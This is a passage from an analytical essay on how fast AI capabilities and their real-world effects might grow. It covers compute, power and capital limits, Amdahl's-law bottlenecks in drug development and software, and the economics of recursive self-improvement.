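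The rate also rests on an uneven comparison between whole AI tests and single IQ questions. A test that mixes easy and hard questions takes longer to go from 10 to 90 per cent than any one of its questions does, and its designers choose the mix. On one set of unpublished IQ questions, AI models' scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in mid-2026, or roughly 15 points a year. The author treats this as a lower limit because the models' uneven abilities slow the rise of the total score. Nobody could measure an IQ of 1,000, so that figure is only the result of adding 50 points for each tenfold increase.

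Even if the exchange rate is right, a tenfold advantage could require little extra compute. Raising the chance of success from 10 to 90 per cent multiplies the odds by 81, so multiplying them by ten takes about 26 IQ points, or 3.3 times the effective compute. A system 100 points above someone would have more than 6,000 times that person's odds on the same question. The argument casts doubt on predictions of an IQ in the thousands, but not on the possibility that a system could be far better than people at most mental work.

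### How fast effective compute grows

Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates to get their estimate of a tenfold rise in effective compute:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

The three rates are for spending on hardware, the compute a dollar buys, and the efficiency of algorithms. The researchers round the result down to 10.

Other researchers have different figures for each factor. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips' value for money improves by about 30 per cent a year and that capital spending by the largest cloud companies grows by about 70 per cent. Together these give only 2.2-fold annual growth in compute. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster, by about 4.5 times a year since 2010 according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. They also add a factor of 3, based on an informal estimate by Anthropic, for improvements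 after pre-training, such as better use of tools. Genewein and colleagues cite a study that puts algorithmic gains at 6-fold a year instead of 3-fold.

| Assumptions | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Total per year | Time to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | 1.5 × 2.5 | 3 | 11 | 11 months |
| The same, with faster algorithmic gains | 1.5 × 2.5 | 6 | 22 | 9 months |
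| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 4.5 | 3 × 3 | 40 | 7 months |
| Spending grows like the cloud companies' | 1.3 × 1.7 | 3 | 6.6 | 15 months |
| Spending stays flat | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 18 months |

Over ten years, the gap between 6.6 and 40 compounds to a factor of about 70 million, so a forecast for the 2030s depends mainly on which row the forecaster picks.

The highest growth rates for compute are also the hardest to sustain. The leading developers have increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's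 supply.

### Chips and memory

By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, which launched in 2022. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is weak, and buyers may have been waiting for the next generation of chips.

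The supply of computing power is still growing quickly, but demand exceeds it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, twice as much compute as in the previous quarter. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, and that Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages.

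Memory is often a tighter limit than calculation when a model answers questions, because the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory to produce a token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model whose trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the parameters takes about 0.9 milliseconds. A single pass can serve hundreds of users, but the rack must also read a separate record of each user's text, which grows with the text. In Epoch's simplified model, adding users stops helping at about 870 when each request is 8,000 tokens long, and at about 130 when it is 25,000.

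Long requests therefore use up capacity very quickly. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens a second in reply to 8,000-token requests, but only 500 million in reply to 128,000-token requests, which are more typical of agents. It puts demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year, while capacity grows 3.4-fold. Demand would already exceed supply if it is at the top of that range and requests are long, but not until about 2030 if it is at the bottom and requests are short. A shortage would raise prices, and Epoch expects ordinary users to respond by moving to smaller models.

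Newer chips are easing the memory limit. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for calculation had grown 2.6-fold. Epoch's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models. Chips and memory are therefore more likely to limit how many people can use the best systems, and at what price, than to stop developers from building them.

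### Electricity

OpenAI's data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so their capacity roughly tripled each year. The world uses about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average. If the tripling continued, OpenAI alone would need that much by late 2032, so the growth has to slow within a few years.

Forecasts for the industry are far below that level. The Information cites a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey that data centres could need 156 gigawatts by 2030, or 4 to 5 per cent of current world electricity use. The world can generate that much, but developers need it soon and in particular places. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon.

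A site with permits and a large, finished grid connection is much scarcer than empty land. To get around this, Anthropic has spread another project, of 1.43 gigawatts, over five sites so that several developers can build at once. This saves time but doesn't reduce the power needed.

More efficient chips reduce the electricity needed for a given amount of compute, but slowly. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025 while its power capacity tripled each year, so each watt provided about a third more compute every year. At that rate, it would take around eight years to get ten times the compute from the same electricity.

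### Capital

Money sets a clearer limit on further growth. Epoch expects capital spending on AI to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, which is almost 1 per cent of world output and takes up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies. Ten times as much would be nearly a tenth of world output, and a hundred times as much would be nearly all of it. Spending can therefore grow about tenfold more, unless AI makes the economy much larger.

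Once the top developers use most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if total spending more than doubled annually. Doubling alone would raise it from $1 trillion in 2027 to $16 trillion in 2031. Individual companies would reach their spending limits sooner. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. If that growth continued, it would be spending $1 trillion a year by around the end of 2028.

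For now, AI companies can borrow to pay for computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines a $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since provided nearly the full $50 billion. Of this, $34.5 billion is for chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the guaranteed debt carries 5.75 per cent interest, while the riskier $4.5 billion without a guarantee carries 8.5 per cent. Google gave similar support to about $15 billion of loans for data centres.

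Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on growth, but The Information calls capital, not compute, the primary bottleneck. It cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and calculates that the data centres in McKinsey's projection could cost close to $7 trillion.

Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, so its loans are good evidence that investors will lend to a developer whose revenue is growing fast. They are much weaker evidence about whether investors would lend after a bad year, because a slump in demand for AI would at once hurt Anthropic, reduce the resale value of the chips and damage the suppliers that guaranteed the debt.

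### If revenue stopped growing

Suppose AI revenue stopped growing but companies kept spending $1 trillion a year. The stock of chips would still increase for some time. If the stock had tripled in the past year, two-thirds of it would be new. Five more years of equal purchases would then make it 4.3 times as large, even if chips didn't improve. This assumes no chips wear out.

Chips would probably also keep improving. If a dollar buys 30 to 50 per cent more compute each year, a fixed budget buys ten times as much after six to nine years. That is between one and two tenfold increases in a decade. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, they would add nearly five more. Together, these gains would give about six tenfold increases in effective compute without any growth in spending. But researchers need compute for experiments, so algorithmic progress might slow too.

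Companies probably couldn't keep spending $1 trillion a year under these conditions. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue was less than a tenth of the industry's capital spending. This comparison exaggerates the gap because much of that spending also supports advertising, cloud computing and other developers, but investors are clearly paying for expected growth. If the growth stopped, spending would probably fall.

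### Ord's case for a slowdown

Ord expects progress from compute to slow even if investment doesn't fall, partly because of the cost of inference (running a trained model). A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users. But as a specialist explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, a provider's costs rise roughly tenfold if people use a model ten times as much. Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer answers, so most of the improvement comes with a higher cost each time the model is used.

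Ord also thinks developers are running out of an easy source of growth. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of the training budget, so developers could expand it quickly by moving compute from other work. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), he estimated that they could increase it about tenfold before it matched pre-training. They could then increase it tenfold again, because OpenAI had already used that much compute to pre-train GPT-4.5. After that, the whole training budget has to grow. He expected slight slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+", with scaling perhaps half as important as before. He also thought benchmarks may hide part of the slowdown, because reinforcement learning mostly helps on tasks with verifiable rewards.

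Epoch's main reply is that the price of any given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of FrontierMath. Eight months later, a newer model needed about 5 million, and the cost had fallen to about a third even though each token was more expensive. At the fastest rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch concedes that these price falls may overstate progress, because developers often make cheap models by distilling expensive ones, and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar work.

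Part of the rise in running costs may also be harmless. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that models use more compute partly because they now complete larger tasks, just as a person costs more for ten hours of work than for one. Higher costs are a problem only if they rise faster than the value of the work, and Redwood thinks most recent progress probably doesn't depend on unsustainable growth of this kind.

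Epoch's reply is convincing about the cost of using AI, but less so about how fast the best systems will improve. Falling prices make last year's abilities cheap, but the next tenfold increase in training compute still has to come from more chips, better algorithms or more money. If the first system ten times better than a human at some job costs too much to use, customers may have to wait only a couple of years for the price to fall, but a shortage of training compute could delay the system itself for much longer.

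## Why faster thinking does not speed up everything

A system that thinks ten times better than a person, and is cheap enough to use everywhere, might not deliver ten times the results. Most jobs also involve steps that better thinking can't speed up, such as waiting for cells to grow or for a committee to meet. The essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the example of a crane operator, who needs a lot of skill but can't lift anything faster than the crane does.

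### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run side by side. The rule that bears his name applies to any job with several steps. Suppose AI makes a fraction p of a job s times faster. That fraction now takes p/s of the original time and the rest still takes 1 − p, so the whole job speeds up by a factor of

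S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a ten-hour job includes eight hours of thinking. An AI that thinks ten times faster would cut those eight hours to 48 minutes. The other two hours wouldn't change, so the job would take 2 hours 48 minutes, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even instant thinking would leave two hours of work, so the job could never be done more than five times faster.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | That share runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
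|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A tenfold gain requires AI to speed up at least 90 per cent of the job, and at exactly 90 per cent the thinking would have to take no time.

The law assumes that the steps stay the same, which is reasonable for a system that only thinks faster. A system that thinks better might skip some of the slow steps. A chemist who finds the right compound on the second attempt rather than the tenth avoids eight rounds of waiting. A company can also run many jobs at once, so it may finish ten times as many each year even though each takes as long as before.

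### Developing a drug

Drug development shows how much of a job can lie outside thinking. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated the typical length of each step and the share of candidates that pass it:

| Step | Years | What takes the time | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that act on the target | 1.0 | Thinking and laboratory experiments | 80% |
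| Turn the best into promising candidates | 1.5 | Thinking and laboratory experiments | 75% |
| Refine a candidate | 2.0 | Thinking, chemistry and animal experiments | 85% |
| Check safety before human use | 1.0 | Animal experiments | 69% |
| Phase 1 trial, mainly for safety | 1.5 | Recruitment and observation | 54% |
| Phase 2 trial, an early test of benefit | 2.5 | Recruitment and observation | 34% |
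| Phase 3 trial, a large comparison | 2.5 | Recruitment and observation | 70% |
| Submission to launch | 1.5 | Regulation | 91% |

The steps add up to 13.5 years. If the first three consisted entirely of thinking, a system that thinks ten times faster would cut them from 4.5 years to about five months. The drug would then reach patients in 9.5 years, only 1.4 times as fast. Instant thinking would bring the total down to nine years. Treating the first three steps as pure thinking is generous, because chemists spend much of that time making and testing compounds, although people also think during the later steps, when they design trials and analyse the results.

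Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is an extreme case. The company settled on the design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. The first volunteers received the vaccine in March, and US regulators authorised it in December. Designing it took so little of that time that doing it ten times faster would have saved a few days at most.

Better thinking could help more by reducing failures. At the rates in the table, about 12 per cent of the drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market. A system that could always predict which ones would succeed would produce 8.5 times as many drugs from the same number of trials, although each drug would still take years to test. No one knows how close any system could get to this, because many drugs fail for biological reasons that nobody yet understands.

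### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, accepts that such limits are real but thinks AI will find ways around many of them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. He proposes similarly asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

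How much faster thinking speeds up a task depends on what else the task needs. Particle physicists already have plenty of theories but lack the data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and experiments often have to run in sequence because each depends on the last. Laws and habits also slow work down, and some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.

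These limits can loosen over time, because AI can help redesign the slow steps. Biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now have to learn from live animals, or find a more efficient way to run trials. Amodei therefore expects bottlenecks to slow AI at first, but expects AI to gradually work around all except those set by physical law.

His main evidence is the history of biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks these discoveries could come at least ten times as often if the field had many more talented researchers. A small number of people make most of them, and often make more than one, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, since the 1980s, but took another 25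 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

Both points are weaker than they look. Scientists who make one big discovery usually get more money and better students, which also helps them make a second. And biologists had to spend part of the 25 years doing experiments to find out that CRISPR was a defence system and how it cut DNA. A smarter researcher might have chosen those experiments sooner, but would still have had to do them.

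Amodei concludes that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. These views are consistent because some steps must happen in order, while separate projects can run side by side. If a discovery takes five successive rounds of experiments and each round takes a year, it will take five years however intelligent the researchers are. But a large enough workforce could pursue thousands of such discoveries at the same time.

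He makes a similar argument about clinical trials, which he thinks are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The statistics support him. For a standard trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real benefit, the number of patients needed in each of two groups is roughly

n = 16 / d<sup>2</sup>

where d is the average benefit divided by the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. A drug with a small benefit (d = 0.2) needs 800 patients in total, and one with a large benefit (d = 0.8) needs only 50. If hospitals recruit 20 patients a month, the first trial takes 40 months to fill and the second takes two and a half.

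However, a drug that works well can still have rare side effects. If a side effect harms one patient in 1,000, a trial must give the drug to about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. A larger benefit also does not shorten the wait for results when the drug is meant to prevent something that happens years later.

### The reply from "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think the delays extend well beyond the laboratory. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, the adoption of those products by individual people or firms, and their wider spread through society. This wider spread may require changes to companies, social norms and laws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be especially slow where mistakes can endanger people.

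In their view, smarter AI can't simply remove these delays. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, and should stay there. For instance, a hospital's approval process doesn't get shorter when a model improves its own code. Their disagreement with Amodei is therefore partly about what people will choose to allow.

Narayanan compares AI to the electrification of factories. Many factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they rearranged their buildings around many small motors. He also cites estimates that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those estimates date from 2024, so they are better evidence of how adoption starts than of its level now.

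The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the slow spread and the strict speed limits. The history of electricity partly supports each side, since reorganising around it took decades but eventually happened. Unlike electric motors, AI might also help with the reorganisation.

### Measured gains in software

Software is a good place to look for these bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record every step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it becomes part of the product.

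The company reached the goal in ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, the researchers compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed in the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They cautiously estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Developers made about 12 per cent more pull requests when they started using the tools, and the rest of the effect came as they used them more.

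The bottleneck then moved to review. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold but its reviewers only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with written human comments fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose about twentyfold in nine months, to $856 per developer per month.

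Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. But the study can't show how much the additional code was worth. The company didn't assign the tools at random, and its unlimited AI budgets and many new projects made it a close to ideal setting for them. In code repositories created before 2022, the estimated gain was only 12 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero.

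Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further towards the customer. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With the full set of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the gains were:

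| Measure | Multiple after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers saved 180 per cent more sets of changes but released only 30 per cent more software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not.

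Demirer and colleagues explain this pattern by a low elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. If the first stage produces A times as much and human effort at the next stage stays fixed, the next stage's output rises by a factor of

G = (θA<sup>−3</sup> + 1 − θ)<sup>−1/3</sup>

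θ is the percentage rise in output from the first 1 per cent rise in the earlier stage's work. If θ is 0.5, ten times as much code raises output by 26 per cent, and unlimited code raises it by barely more. Even if θ is 0.9, unlimited code only slightly more than doubles output. This limit is stricter than Amdahl's law because effort on the remaining steps is fixed, which the researchers call a simplification. Under Amdahl's law, people can spend the time they save on those steps.

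Their study is also observational, and they could judge quality only indirectly, from downloads and ratings. The study largely misses software that companies write for internal use. Counting releases may also understate the gain, because a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one.

A third study, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), found an even smaller effect. The researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million commits. They estimate that AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States but has raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6 per cent. Much of what AI writes presumably replaces code that people would have written anyway.

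### When AI does the whole job

These gaps may have more to do with how people organise work than with AI. Human review slows down AI-written code because companies require it. A system that wrote, reviewed, tested and released software by itself wouldn't have to wait for a person. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the gain from a fully automated stage is potentially unlimited, but people are still a bottleneck if any later stage needs them.

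Under Amdahl's law, small gains today can also be followed by large ones later. Suppose a project is 40 per cent coding, 30 per cent review, 20 per cent testing and 10 per cent approval. If AI does only the coding ten times faster, the whole project runs 1.6 times faster. Speeding up review as well raises the gain to 2.7 times, adding testing raises it to 5.3, and adding approval raises it to 10. Each step adds more than the one before, even though each is a smaller part of the job. Companies therefore have a growing incentive to automate the remaining tasks, and Genewein and colleagues expect this kind of pressure on tasks that still need people.

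The company that He and colleagues studied handed much of its review to AI within months, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset got no review at all, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing for the rest. These findings are evidence against the claim that firms will always wait for human approval, at least where no law requires it. They are weaker evidence that firms can safely skip human approval, because He and colleagues' measures would miss defects that take years to cause trouble.

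Automation can't remove every bottleneck. If people have no time for more apps, producing apps faster won't make them use more. A patient can refuse to join a trial, and voters may want a human official to decide whether a medicine is safe. Experiments also take time no matter who runs them.

### Automated laboratories

Robots that run experiments chosen by AI can reduce delays in laboratory work. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 designed chemical mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and Ginkgo's robots tested them and sent back the results. Over six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the system cut the cost of making the protein by 40 per cent compared with the best earlier method. However, the companies have an interest in the result, the experiment covered only one protein, and people still handled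 some of the materials.

The robots in the experiment tested an average of 6,000 mixtures in each round, far more than a person could, but they couldn't start a round until they had the results of the last. Experiments may also have to wait for cells to grow. If human cells divide once a day, growing a thousand into a million takes about ten days, whether a robot or a student looks after them.

Faster experiments also require reliable ways to interpret the results. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials, partly because the software had misread the X-ray measurements.

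Even excellent automated laboratories would leave most of the drug timetable unchanged. If AI and robots made all the work before human trials ten times faster, including the animal experiments, that work would take about seven months instead of 5.5 years. The trials and the regulatory process would still take eight years, so the whole process would be only 1.6 times as fast. A tenfold gain would require getting from the first search for a molecule to launch in 16 months.

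Amodei thinks a drug that works very well could get through trials and approval in about a year. That is much harder for a drug against ageing, because its benefits may take decades to appear. Researchers could shorten the wait if they found a blood marker that reliably predicted how long people would stay healthy, but they would need records that follow patients for many years to check that it did.

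## Whether AI research on AI can sustain itself

AI research has fewer slow physical steps than drug development because most of it is writing code and running experiments on computers. AI systems could therefore speed up the work that produces their successors. If each generation sped up the development of the next by enough, a system far above human level might follow the first human-level one within months.

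The British mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Researchers now call the loop recursive self-improvement.

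A weak form of the loop already exists. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. Genewein and colleagues add that AI can improve its successors by producing better training data or dividing work among specialised agents.

Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, because a machine that can design a better one may design one that is only slightly better. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, the third is 5 per cent better than the second, and the gain keeps halving. Each machine is better than the last, but the series levels off about 21 per cent above the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also argues that there may be no explosion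 if improvements get harder to find or if the loop runs short of something it needs.

### The returns parameter

Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends largely on the returns to software research, called *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a simple model. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, and after the next doubling they can run four. What happens next depends on how quickly the work gets harder:

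| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Fading loop | Accelerating loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

Research gets harder in both cases, but the number of researchers doubles each time efficiency does. The loop therefore fades if each doubling takes more than twice as many papers as the last, and accelerates if it takes fewer than twice as many. In the accelerating example, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

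More generally, each doubling takes

2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. Forethought considers what would happen if the first doubling after full automation took a month. With an *r* of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, so the next ones take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With an *r* of 3, each takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and the next ones take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

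Efficiency can still grow tenfold when *r* is below 1, though each further tenfold gain takes longer. A tenfold gain takes 3.3 doublings, or about five months when *r* is 0.7 and two months when it is 3. But ten times the efficiency only lets the same chips run ten times as many copies, and those copies may not be able to solve harder problems. Forethought tries to include improvements in ability by treating each one as the efficiency gain that would add the same amount of useful thinking, but nobody has a good way to measure that equivalence.

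### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human research effort has grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists estimates from Forethought, from Erdil and colleagues, from Davidson and Houlden, and from Ho and Whitfill, along with a new one:

| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
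|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought | Several fields | – | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The estimates also depend on rough measures of effort, such as the number of researchers in a field, which doesn't reflect changes in the average researcher's ability. Forethought's range is higher partly because it allows for gains the usual measures miss. Forethought suggests that improvements in ability might double *r*, and that improvements made after the main training run might double it again.

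The more serious problem is that computing power was growing rapidly throughout the periods studied. Some of the progress these estimates attribute to researchers may have come from larger experiments. Researchers may also have found easy improvements each time they had enough computing power to try something new, and those would run out if computing power stopped growing. For these reasons, Forethought lowers its range to about 0.5 to 2 for a loop on fixed hardware. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a larger correction. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of the contribution to research, effective returns fall roughly threefold, to below 1.

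### Ideas get harder to find

In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. AI research has probably used up some of its easy ideas too. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from, each of which can be done only once.

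The numbers behind Bloom's finding imply a high value of *r*, even though the finding is often used as an argument against an intelligence explosion. Over four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, which puts *r* at around 5. Forethought reports similar estimates for hardware, of about 7 over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, although it thinks they may be somewhat too high. Chips improved steadily rather than explosively because people did the research, and better chips didn't produce more people to do it.

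Artificial researchers would remove that restriction. Genewein and colleagues point out that a company could run about 20 times as many within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Training 20 times as many human scientists would take years. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after about 15 months.

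This is a good reply to the claim that research must slow down for lack of researchers, but a single 18-fold increase might not sustain progress for long. Tadepalli estimates that staff numbers at the leading AI companies have been growing about 2.4-fold a year, which amounts to 18-fold in a little over three years. If progress needs research effort to keep growing that fast, the supply of artificial researchers has to keep growing too. On fixed hardware, that growth requires further gains in efficiency, so the answer again depends on *r*.

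In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the claim of sustained accelerating growth is extraordinary and needs much better evidence than its supporters have given. He cites physical limits, bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has led to only linear improvement in areas such as chess.

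The chess argument is weak because, as Ord showed, linear growth in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad's demand for better evidence is still reasonable, because many of the ranges for *r* include values below 1. His point about bottlenecks is the hardest to answer, since AI companies need computing power for experiments as well as researchers to plan them.

### When experiments need more computing power

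An AI company could have millions of artificial researchers and still have to wait for its experiments to finish. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. Whitfill and Wu use the same kind of formula that Demirer and colleagues applied to software:

R = (γK<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

R is the effective research effort, K is the computing power for experiments, L is research labour, γ is the weight on computing power, and σ is the elasticity. Suppose that both inputs start at 1, that they have equal weights, and that σ is 0.5. The formula then becomes

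R = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

With ten times the labour and the same computing power, R is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. As labour grows without limit, R approaches 2, so if progress is proportional to research effort, adding artificial researchers could at most double its pace. At an elasticity of 1, ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the research effort, and at 2 it gives 4.3 times. In both of these cases, adding labour can increase research effort without limit.

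Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion on fixed hardware is plausible only if the elasticity is at least 1. Below 1, extra labour soon stops helping, so progress could accelerate only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would produce an explosion by themselves. They find this fairly implausible, and it has not happened so far.

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used much more of it per employee. This suggests that computing power is a good substitute for researchers. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which is high enough to allow an intelligence explosion.

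But the largest models also grew, so each experiment on a model near the frontier needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power by how many such experiments a company could run, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

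The two estimates support opposite conclusions, and the data are too poor to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for how OpenAI divided its computing power between research and training in 2024, and had to apply that ratio to every company and year. That assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

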